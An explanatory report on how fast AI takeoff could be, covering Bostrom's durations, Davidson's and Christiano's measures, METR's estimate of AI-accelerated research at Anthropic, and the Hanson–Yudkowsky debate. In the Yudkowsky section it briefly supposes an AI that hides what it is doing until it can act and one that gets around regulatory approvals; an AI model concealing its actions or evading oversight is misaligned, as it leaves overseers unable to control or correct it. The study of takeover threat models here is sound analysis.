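# Fast versus slow AI takeoff: how quickly a human-level AI could gain compute and absorb human knowledge

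## The two trajectories and the background they need

*Takeoff* is the passage from AI about as capable as people to AI far more capable than people. Researchers' estimates of how long it would last range from minutes to centuries. The idea that it might be short goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Much of the debate's present vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Duration matters because it limits what anyone can do once takeoff has begun. Thirty years is long enough to pass a law, see it fail and pass a better one, while in a single weekend people would have only the preparations they had already made.

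### One starting point, two accounts

Suppose a company finishes training an AI that knows about as much as a well-read professional and works about as well as one.

In the fast account, the company owns far more chips than one such AI needs, and within hours it has a hundred thousand copies running. The copies read the scientific literature, the world's published code and the company's own files, and they pool what they find. Some of them work on the AI's own software and discover how to get the same work from half the chips. That doubles the number of copies, and the larger workforce finds the next efficiency gain sooner. The AI also earns money and rents more chips. Within months, or within days in the most extreme versions, it does in an afternoon what a research institute does in a year, and the people who built it can no longer follow its work.

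The slow account begins with the same AI on the same morning. Most of the company's chips are busy serving customers, and the factories that make new ones already run at capacity. The AI has little left to read, because its makers trained it on most of the available text. To test its ideas for a better successor, it has to wait for time on the same chips, and the successor then needs a training run of several months. The successor is better, but by a smaller margin than last time, because the easy savings are gone. In biology, the AI has to wait for cells to grow before it can test its proposals. It does pull far ahead of people after ten or thirty years, but in the meantime people have used each version, argued over it and regulated it.

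Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe what could make takeoff fast or slow. They look mainly to software for an acceleration that would compress years of progress into months or less, because software improvements can be used immediately in further AI research, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. They weigh this possibility against diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take time, such as training runs. They conclude that the acceleration is possible but that the evidence is preliminary and mixed. The paper's contributors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and some work at companies that are trying to automate this research.

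### Training, running and copying a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called *parameters*, and a program that uses them to predict what comes next in a text. *Training* sets the parameters. The training software splits text into *tokens*, units of about three quarters of an English word, and has the model assign a probability to every possible next token. It then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the true next token more likely. After trillions of tokens the model predicts well, but only because its parameters have come to hold a great deal of information about what the text describes. Nobody can reliably predict the next line of a chemistry textbook without knowing some chemistry. Developers then add a stage in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics and programming, and learns from the attempts that succeed. According to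 Chan and colleagues, training a leading model can take three months or more.

*Inference* is running the finished model, with its parameters fixed. The model produces one token, adds it to the text and computes the next. *Compute* is computing power for AI, measured in chips, arithmetic operations (FLOP) or operations per second. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, uses the rule of thumb that producing a token takes two operations for every parameter active in producing it. OpenAI's GPT-5, with an estimated 50 to 300 billion active parameters, would then need 100 to 600 billion operations per token, or roughly 70 to 400 trillion for a 500-word page.

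A trained model is a file. The company pays for training once, and after that anyone with the file and free chips can start another copy in about the time it takes to load, whereas a second engineer takes as long to educate as the first. The number of copies that can run is therefore the available compute divided by what one copy uses. Denain and Rivière's *How fast could robot production scale up?* contrasts this with robots, which factories would still have to build from real components even if their abilities jumped overnight. Copies can also divide up a job. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that when an Anthropic engineer asked the company's model Claude Fable 5.2 for a prototype operating system, the model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents (separately running copies with their own tasks) for eight days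 and produced a system that boots on a laptop.

Epoch AI points out that millions of copies of an AI could accumulate knowledge much faster than people do if they learned from their work and shared the results. Pooling what they learn is harder than the fast account suggests, because a copy does not ordinarily change its parameters while it works. The other copies can use what it has worked out only if it writes notes that they read, or if the developer trains the model further on a record of its work.

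People who discuss an AI "gaining compute" also tend to conflate effects that arrive at different speeds. As soon as extra chips are free, they can run more copies of the AI or let each copy think longer about a problem. They can also train a larger successor, but that takes months.

### Knowing things and getting things done

Descriptions of takeoff often start from "human-level" AI without specifying whether the level is one of knowledge or of ability. Knowledge is what a system can recall and explain, while ability is what it can get done to the standard of whoever wanted it done. In people the two grow together, since most of us learn a trade by practising it, but in language models they have developed unevenly.

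Leading models have far broader knowledge than any person. Someone who read for eight hours every day for sixty years, at 250 words a minute, would read about 3.5 billion tokens, while leading models are trained on trillions. No person knows enzyme kinetics, Byzantine tax law and several thousand other subjects, even at a student's level.

The record on ability is uneven. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), the entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick describes asking Fable 5.2 to rebuild a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model covered all 35 major works on the list, read through Auden's published scholarship and had other agents check its claims, and Mollick found no major errors. But its first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests, and its second was a children's game about ringing bells. The model fixed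 each problem in minutes once he complained, but detected none of them by itself. A research paper he asked it to write grew to 182 pages because every criticism led to a new analysis and the model never cut anything.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, measures something similar at scale with its Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the result. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (2026) reports a success rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, an earlier model in the same line, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index first appeared. Despite this steep rise, about five in six projects still fall below the standard of the professional who originally did the work.

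The fast account requires an AI that starts with human-level ability, above all at improving AI. If human-level knowledge and plenty of chips were enough to carry an AI far beyond people within days, it would have happened already, since models' knowledge became broader than any one person's some years ago.

### Bostrom's durations and his equation

Katja Grace, a researcher who ran an online reading group on Bostrom's book, summarised his chapter on takeoff speed in *Superintelligence 6* (2014). Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. He chose these categories because a takeoff's duration determines which responses are feasible. The Oxford researchers Cotton-Barratt and Ord instead count months, weeks or days as fast, and years or decades as slow. Bostrom would call both a six-month and a five-year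 takeoff moderate, while they would call the first fast and the second slow, so "fast" and "slow" are unclear without a stated duration.

To reason about which duration is likely, Bostrom writes

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

where *optimization power* is the effort going into improving the system and *recalcitrance* is how strongly the system resists improvement. As Grace remarks, the equation is true by definition. All the substance lies in what one assumes about the two quantities.

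Bostrom expects recalcitrance to vary a good deal between routes. Making organisations smarter is hard. The world spends enormous effort on it and becomes a couple of percent more productive a year. He thinks recalcitrance could be low for AI, because a project might simply buy much more hardware, or because a system that had just learned to read well could absorb what civilisation has already written. He expects optimization power to grow first because success attracts money and people, and later because the AI passes *crossover*, the point after which it does most of the work of improving itself. He concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff (minutes to years) is likely, but doesn't rule out a slow one (decades).

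Before crossover, the feedback can be very weak. In Grace's example, Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. If its staff spend about 0.5% of their working time searching, they save 0.05% of their working time, and the next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast.

A small calculation shows how much the speed of takeoff depends on the assumptions. In it, capability starts at 1, for human level, and initially rises by 1 unit a year. Takeoff ends when capability reaches 10. Effort either stays constant, as with a research team of fixed size, or comes from the AI and grows in proportion to its capability. Recalcitrance can fall in inverse proportion to capability, stay constant, or rise in proportion to it.

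| Recalcitrance | Constant effort from people | Effort from the AI, growing with its capability |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as capability rises | 2.3 years | 0.9 years |
| Stays constant | 9 years | 2.3 years |
| Rises with capability | 49.5 years | 9 years |

With constant effort and constant recalcitrance, the AI gains one unit of capability a year and takes nine years to grow from 1 to 10. If recalcitrance falls instead, growth becomes exponential and the same gain takes 2.3 years, the natural logarithm of 10. If the AI also supplies the effort, the rate of change equals the square of its capability, which reaches 2 after six months, 6 after ten months and 12 after eleven. The formula gives infinite capability at the end of the first year, which no real system can reach, so recalcitrance must stop falling before then.

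Two of the durations in the table appear twice because doubling the effort has the same effect on the equation as halving the recalcitrance. One therefore cannot tell from a curve of rising capability alone whether more effort went in or the problem got easier, and the two have different implications for what happens next. The scale from 1 to 10 is a convenience, since there is no agreed unit of intelligence.

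### Where AI stands in December 2026

On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets software check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) treats the result as possible evidence that superintelligence is close, but adds that such skill may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding. Three days before the announcement, Epoch AI had published a trial of six models, including Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own office. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none of them met its standard for an employee.

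AI research is speeding up. According to Chan and colleagues, AI did 1% of Anthropic's research and development work with only broad human supervision in March 2026, and 26% by August. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks on the company's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reproduces these figures. Human researchers still direct the work. The estimate covers one company, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) notes that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing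 more detailed estimates. If the pace doubled and then held steady, ten years of progress would take five, still far longer than days or months. It matters more whether the pace keeps rising, which one year of data cannot show.

### What an estimate has to answer

Any numerical estimate of takeoff speed depends on an assumption, stated or not, about how much compute the AI would have at the start. That amount depends on the *hardware overhang*, the existing compute that a new AI could immediately use to become much more capable or numerous. An AI that needs a whole data centre to do one person's job starts from a very different position than one that can run as a million copies on its first day.

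The estimate also depends on how fast the supply of compute grows. Epoch AI found that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, and at that pace a tenfold increase takes about two and a half years. An AI could increase its own compute faster than that by renting chips now used for other work, but only until it had rented them all.

Takeoff speed also depends on how quickly the AI absorbs human knowledge. If there is a large *content overhang*, meaning recorded knowledge that the AI has not yet absorbed, it could improve quickly by reading. But if the AI learned to read by training on most of the public internet, the knowledge it still lacks is mainly private, newly written or unwritten, and obtaining it may take longer than reading it.

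The last question is whether each better AI shortens the wait for the next. In the table above, moving the effort from people to the AI shortens takeoff from nine years to 2.3 if recalcitrance stays constant. If recalcitrance rises in step with capability, the AI's effort only offsets the rise, and takeoff still lasts nine years. The answer also depends on the supply of compute, because AIs doing research, like human researchers, need chips to test their ideas.

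## Choosing where takeoff starts, where it ends and how to measure it

Two people can agree on every date in a history of AI and still disagree about whether takeoff was fast, because they start and stop the clock at different events. Take this invented history:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2029 | AI could take over 20% of the world's cognitive work |
| July 2034 | AI can do everything that human AI researchers do |
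| January 2035 | AI can do every cognitive task as well as a professional |
| September 2035 | AI is far better than people at nearly every cognitive task |
| During 2036 | World output doubles within a year, after growing by half over the previous five years |

Depending on the yardstick, this takeoff is fast, moderate or slow.

### Starting the clock at human level or earlier

Bostrom measures takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence. In the invented history that takes eight months, a moderate takeoff in his terms. His measure is closest to the plain meaning of takeoff, but it needs a test for when AI reaches each level, and neither level has an accepted test. The research group AI Impacts describes the criteria for takeoff as "generally ambiguous". *Superintelligence 6* describes Bostrom's curve as passing a point where one AI is as capable as all of civilisation before reaching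 "strong superintelligence", so measuring only to the earlier point gives a shorter takeoff.

The start is also hard to choose, because AI's abilities are so uneven. If human level means matching people at everything, takeoff doesn't start until the AI's weakest skill reaches that level, and by then the AI may be far ahead of people at most other skills. Takeoff then looks short partly because much of the change came before the chosen start.

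In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) sets out to measure that earlier stretch, from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate 100%. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does, so even a plumber's work includes some. He weights each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that adapting the work to AI would be profitable, and that organisations could finish adapting it within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough compute to run AI in place of everyone who does those tasks, but nobody has to have adopted it yet.

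Davidson admits that starting at 20% is fairly arbitrary. With a 5% threshold, a few isolated successes such as self-driving cars could count as the start of takeoff, and with a 50% threshold, AI might already have transformed the economy before takeoff began. He estimates that a fifth of cognitive work is worth about $10 trillion a year, since world output is about $100 trillion and roughly half of it goes to workers.

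In the invented history, takeoff as Davidson defines it lasts six years, which many recent writers would call slow. It ends in January 2035, when takeoff as Bostrom defines it begins. One person can therefore say that takeoff took six years and another that it took eight months, even if they agree about what happened.

Changing where takeoff starts can also change a forecast when the forecaster's beliefs stay the same. In his forum summary, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson gives a 25% chance that AI goes from being able to do 20% of all cognitive work to 100% in less than a year, and a 50% chance that this takes less than three years. If he counts from 20% to 100% of the tasks in AI research instead, the chances fall to 10% and 30%. He expects AI to automate AI research before the rest of the economy, so it would already be speeding up its own development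 by the time it could do 20% of all cognitive work. Starting at 20% of AI research adds the slower years before that.

This percentage is hard to measure in practice. As Davidson points out, the economy keeps adding new tasks, and one has to decide how cheaply AI must do a task for it to count. Existing tests don't measure the percentage. For example, the 15.8% success rate on the Remote Labor Index is a share of selected freelance projects, so it doesn't show that AI is just below Davidson's threshold for the start of takeoff.

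### World output

In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that doesn't require a definition of intelligence. In the wording that AI Impacts quotes, takeoff is slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year doubling. If the one-year doubling comes first, takeoff is fast. Economists already collect the data, and the test shows how much AI has changed the world before the steepest growth begins. Even a slow takeoff would require rapid growth. World output has to grow 19% a year to double in four years, whereas at 3% a year it takes about 23 years.

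The takeoff in the invented history is fast by this test. Output grows by half in the five years to January 2036, so no four-year period before then contains a doubling, and it then doubles during 2036. Suppose instead that firms adopt AI sooner, but AI gains each ability on the same date as before. Output starts at 100 in January 2031 and reaches 205 in January 2035, 300 in January 2036 and 650 in January 2037. Output now doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year, so the takeoff is slow by the same test, although AI's abilities have not changed.

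The slides for *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish *capabilities takeoff speed*, which is how quickly AI improves, from *impact takeoff speed*, which is how quickly its effect on the world grows. Economic output measures impact, which can trail capability by years while firms reorganise their work. Davidson considered measuring takeoff by how long economic growth takes to rise from 5% to 30% a year. That would be easy to measure, but bottlenecks might hold growth back even as AI's abilities exploded.

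Output can be a misleading measure even without any delay in adoption. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an economy in which AI's contribution grows for years but is too small to notice in the total until just before it dominates. Christiano replied with simple arithmetic. If total output is the sum of human and AI output, and AI output triples every year, the total first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output. Four years before that, AI output was about 1% of human output, so the total has very nearly doubled since then. Ordinary growth in human output is enough to complete the doubling and make the takeoff slow. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only half of human output. The total has then grown by only about half in the previous four years,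 or somewhat more with ordinary human growth. The takeoff is therefore fast, even though AI output grows at a steady rate in both cases.

Christiano thought real takeoffs would be slower than this model implies, partly because people and AI produce more together than the sum of what each produces alone. He also expected some plausible measures of output to show a fast takeoff and others a slow one, depending on how much weight AI research is given relative to other intellectual work.

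### Milestones in AI research

Another approach times the automation of AI research itself. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines these milestones:

- An *Automated Coder* can do all of an AI project's coding and replace its entire coding staff.
- A *Superhuman AI Researcher* can do all the research and development, with judgement about experiments that matches the best human researcher's.
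- A *Superintelligent AI Researcher* is ahead of the project's best human researcher by twice as much as that person is ahead of the median researcher.
- A *Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI* is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- An *Artificial Superintelligence* is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

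In the invented history, 14 months pass between the Superhuman AI Researcher and superintelligence. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses "takeoff" for this interval. Some of the AI Futures Project's forecasts start earlier, at the Automated Coder, so they cover a longer interval.

These milestones directly track how much AI helps build better AI, and a company could observe them well before they affected the economy. However, little data exists on them. The AI Futures Project extrapolates METR's measurements of *time horizon*, which is how long a software task can be, in human working time, before AI usually fails at it. It also estimates AI's *research taste*, its skill at choosing research directions and learning from experiments. Many of its other inputs are guesses. METR found that changing one parameter, which sets whether successive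 doublings of the time horizon get easier, could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

The later milestones also require a scale on which one lead can be twice as large as another. The AI Futures Project calls its conversion from research ability to general ability very rough. A short interval between research milestones is therefore weak evidence about how soon AI would surpass people in areas such as surgery planning or diplomacy.

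### Speed as a multiple of an earlier rate

The length of a takeoff is known only once it is over, but a company can compare its current rate of progress with an earlier one at any time. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic's policy sets a warning threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to the research. To meet the threshold, automation must also be a plausible cause of the speedup, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

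People have looked at largely the same evidence and disagreed about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. In August 2026 the company said its models had not, as Luisa Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of mid-July already had. In November, days after Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted evidence, concluded that the company appeared to be past it.

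The estimated speedup in AI progress depends on which models one counts and which period one compares them with. METR's central estimate for Anthropic was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump, at Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old pace. The unreleased models rule that out. Benchmark scores can also overstate a developer's progress. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the Mythos jump, raises the possibility that Anthropic tunes its models more heavily to its internal tests, which would inflate their scores.

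The size of a speed-up also depends on what is being measured. Cotra explains that doubling the overall rate of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Overall progress combines better algorithms with more training compute. If each has supplied half of the growth and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double overall progress. If researchers' labour and the compute for their experiments matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery with the same compute takes nine times as much labour. Cotra puts the increase in labour at four to nine times, then raises it to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. The same company in the same month can therefore be described as two, three or ten times as fast, depending on whether the measure is overall progress, algorithmic progress or research labour.

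### Short, sudden or led by one project

People call a takeoff fast when it is short, when it contains a sudden jump, or when one project pulls far ahead of the rest, but none of these implies the others.

A takeoff is continuous if AI passes through every level of ability on the way up, and it can still be over quickly. If the amount of research that AI can do doubles every month, it grows by about 2.3% a day, yet after a year it is 4,096 times as large. A discontinuous takeoff can also be slow. One discovery could lift AI overnight from well below human level to just above it, and the rest of the takeoff could take twenty years.

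Christiano used "slow" to mean gradual, but many readers took it to mean a long wait. Raemon, in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* (2024), proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead, and argues that a smooth takeoff may well be faster in calendar time than a sharp one. In a smooth takeoff, each generation of AI helps build the next, while in a sharp one AI contributes little to its own development until near the end.

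Suppose human-level AI is ten years of research away at today's pace. It arrives in ten years if AI gives no help along the way, but in 5.7 years if AI's help makes research 20% faster each year. So a gradual rise can bring powerful AI earlier if the same amount of research remains in both cases. Someone who expects a gradual rise because many hard problems are left may reasonably expect a later arrival.

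How far one project gets ahead depends on its initial lead and on how long takeoff lasts. If the second company is two months behind the first and takeoff lasts eight months, the second enters takeoff when the first is a quarter of the way through. If takeoff lasts two weeks, the first finishes more than six weeks before the second begins. A company that owned most of the world's chips might also get far ahead even if takeoff lasted ten years. The economist Robin Hanson, whose objections *Superintelligence 6* mentions, doubted that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the rest of the world. His doubt is compatible with a takeoff that lasts months, if many companies go through it at the same time.

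## Weighing the general arguments for a sudden and for a gradual rise

People argued about takeoff for decades before there were AI systems worth measuring, reasoning from evolution, the history of technology and the idea of a machine that designs machines. Their arguments still underlie most opinions about takeoff speed, including Hanson's doubt that one project could outgrow the rest of the world.

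### Good's argument

Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, an article that later writers usually date to 1965, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. With its unstated steps filled in, his argument runs:

1. Suppose that people build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
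3. The machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines can design still better ones, and so on for many rounds.
5. The gains do not shrink quickly from round to round, and the rounds do not take much longer.
6. Machine intelligence therefore explodes.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that Good left the repetition implicit. Good also left out the condition his argument mostly depends on, which concerns how much each round improves the machine and how long it takes. If the first successor is 20 points better than the original machine, the next adds 10 points, the next 5, and so on, the total gain never exceeds 40 points. If every successor instead adds 20 points but takes twice as long to build as the one before, and the first takes a month, the tenth takes almost 43 years. In both cases, machines keep designing better machines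 without an intelligence explosion.

Good's argument also starts with a machine far more capable than people, which is the end point of takeoff. To apply to takeoff itself, the argument has to work for a machine that is only about as good as people at designing AI. One such machine adds one more designer to the thousands already at work, so how much these machines speed up AI research depends heavily on how many copies can run and how fast they work.

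Good thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, as the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge recalls in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993).

### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the human brain

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about takeoff in late 2008. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly, which Yudkowsky thought likely. Haggstrom (2013) describes the scenario he defended as one in which an AI becomes able to take over the world within perhaps weeks or even hours.

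Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose engineers build tools that help them build better tools. They keep the best ones to themselves until they can enter any industry and undercut everyone in it. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. Tools help improve other tools, and occasionally a group of them improves very fast. But he counted at most three such bursts in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

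The nearest real case Hanson knew was that of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, then led a skilled team that tried this for years. In 1968 they showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that good tools take thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

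He thought much the same about minds. In a post called "I Heart Cyc" he defended Cyc, a project whose staff had spent more than twenty years entering common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. In his view, an AI's ability would depend mainly on how much it knew about many subjects, so no single discovery would let it surpass people in all of them.

Hanson also expected discoveries to spread. A competitor can pull far ahead if quality depends on a few crucial design choices, but leaks, shared standards and trade in parts limit the lead. The pioneers of farming and industry became much less dominant than those of earlier transitions, which he attributed mainly to others being able to copy them. Because he expected a gradual rise, he still thought in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) that it was too early to put a lot of effort into AI risk, partly since people would know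 more about the problem later.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. A mouse makes it easier to edit a document but doesn't change the brain that has the ideas. An AI that rewrites its own program does change the part that has the ideas, and the new version can start on the next rewrite immediately. Hanson answered that he didn't see why AIs would build on their successes any more than human teams with tools do.

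Yudkowsky's main evidence that a small change in design can have an enormous effect is the human brain. He developed the point in a later exchange with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" that humans have, but less than 10% of humans' effect on the world. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks like chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, yet the same brains could later design nuclear plants. Evolution had time to add only a limited number of genes, so he infers that some small changes must bring ability in many fields at once.

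The comparison is good evidence that such changes exist, but weaker evidence of how fast their effects appear. Our species is about 300,000 years old and took up farming about 12,000 years ago, so it had the brain but no farms for about 96% of its history. During that time people accumulated techniques and taught them to their children, which is close to what Hanson meant by content. An AI trained on human writing starts with much of this knowledge, so it doesn't need the long wait our ancestors had, but it also has less to gain from catching up.

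### Christiano's slightly worse AI

In 2018 Christiano gave the gradual view a simpler basis. His argument doesn't depend on how minds work:

1. Before anyone has an incredibly capable AI, someone will have one that is slightly worse.
2. The slightly worse AI will already be very valuable, so people will use it widely and it will change the world almost as much.
3. The incredibly capable AI will therefore arrive in a world that AI has already transformed.

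He supports the second step with an appeal to profit. If a company can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have raised half as much, trained an AI that merely transforms the world, and made enormous profits for six months. The same reasoning applied to self-improvement implies that an AI that can take off in a month will be built before one that can take off in a day, and will already have taken off by then.

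Christiano's gradual takeoff is still quick. He thought that once AI had doubled the speed of AI research, the next doubling might take only six months and the one after that three months. He also gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), by the blogger Scott Alexander.

Christiano responds to the chimpanzee comparison by arguing that evolution selects for offspring, not for the ability to do physics. An ability that isn't being selected for can change abruptly even while the selected trait changes smoothly. AI developers select for usefulness, so usefulness should rise smoothly. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. He said it shows that AI might develop differently from brains but gives no reason to expect the particular smooth curve Christiano has in mind.

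Yudkowsky is willing to grant that a slightly worse AI comes first. He denies that it must have nearly as much effect, and he gives several kinds of example:

- **Missing pieces.** No earlier cryptocurrency had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions.
- **Concealment.** An AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing has reason to wait, while one that can hide everything can act.
- **Regulation.** Researchers can design a vaccine in a day, but selling it takes years of approvals, so a better designer changes little. An AI that could get around the approvals would change a great deal.
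- **Neglected directions.** The Wright brothers' aeroplane and the first nuclear pile were odd projects at the edge of large fields. A decisive AI project could likewise be one that few people are funding, however much money goes into AI as a whole.

The disagreement over neglected directions is partly about money. Yudkowsky saw a broken trend in AlphaGo, the program with which Google's laboratory DeepMind beat the best human Go players. Christiano attributed it to a large laboratory taking over a problem that single programmers had been working on, and he expected no such openings in an industry that had invested trillions. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if research spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. He also thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people refused to let AI speed up AI research and then one day changed their minds.

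### The nuclear pile

Christiano claimed that AI will be mediocre at self-improvement before it is great at it, and Yudkowsky replied with a comparison to nuclear reactors. In a nuclear pile, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. The *multiplication factor* is the number of neutrons in each generation divided by the number in the generation before. Two piles might start with 1,000 neutrons each, one with a factor of 0.999 and the other with a factor of 1.001. After 10,000 generations, the first pile probably has none left and the second has about 22 million, although the factors differ by only 0.2%. As Yudkowsky says, the University of Chicago had an almost self-sustaining pile an hour before it had the first self-sustaining one, and the earlier pile was of little use as a source of power.

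A factor above 1 guarantees growth, but not fast growth. At 1.001, the number of neutrons doubles every 693 generations. If a generation lasts a tenth of a second, a doubling takes 69 seconds. If each generation were an AI that needed six months to produce its successor, a doubling would take almost 350 years. For ability to double every year with six-month generations, the factor would have to be about 1.4. Ord also stresses the length of a generation. In his analysis, growth can't shoot up towards infinity in a finite time unless the generations keep getting shorter.

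The builders of the pile also had warning. Below the threshold, a pile multiplies the neutrons from a steady source by 1/(1 − k), where k is its multiplication factor, so by 10 when k is 0.9, by 100 at 0.99 and by 1,000 at 0.999. Enrico Fermi's team measured this rise as they stacked the layers, so they could predict roughly when the pile would sustain itself. Anyone who watched only its power output would have been surprised. For AI, the closest equivalent to the neutron measurement is how much each generation contributes to building the next, which hardly shows up in economic output.

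### How often technologies have jumped

Both sides in these debates pick their examples. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers extended until 2020, tried to count abrupt jumps systematically. The researchers collected inventions that seemed to bring abrupt progress, chose measures of performance for them and worked out how fast each measure had been rising. They then expressed each new record as years of progress at the old rate. For example, if a measure stands at 600 and rises by 2 a year, an invention that takes it to 800 five years later brings 100 years of progress in five years, a jump of 95 years. They counted jumps of more than ten years, called those of at least 100 years large, and called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point departed from it.

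| | Jumps of more than 10 years | Large jumps | Large and robust jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 10 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 12 |

Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) contain a large and robust jump. AI Impacts had looked for trends that seemed likely to jump, and regards the figure as something like an upper bound. On average, a trend had 0.001 such jumps a year, or about a 1% chance per decade, although many of those years lie in distant centuries with poor data. A forum post, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, separately reports a big discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author guessed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, leaving 4 in 50, or 8%.

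The causes of the jumps are more useful than the percentages. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines the ten events that produced the large, robust jumps. Several involve a threshold. Aeroplanes got steadily faster after 1903, but none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across the Atlantic nonstop until 1919. By then they were about four times as fast as the best liners, so the speed record for crossing the ocean jumped. The first intercontinental missile produced a similar jump in 1957, and Grace thinks someone following the progress of rockets could have predicted it.

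Nuclear weapons are the strongest example for Yudkowsky's view. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. They drew on newly discovered physics, required a critical mass and followed an enormous rise in spending. In the discussion of the LessWrong post *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one participant argues that physics alone doesn't explain the suddenness, because producing enough uranium and plutonium was also part of the work. Another sees this as an attempt to explain away a real break.

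The size of some jumps depends heavily on how they are measured. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was a huge advance for short messages, but it was so slow that a text of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in the same decade, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, though it lost money for years. Its weight was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a trend that was already accelerating.

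The record of past technologies makes it hard to argue that technologies always advance smoothly, or that important ones usually arrive with a jump. It is weaker evidence about AI, because none of those technologies designed its own successor, so the record includes no example of the feedback that Good and Yudkowsky had in mind.

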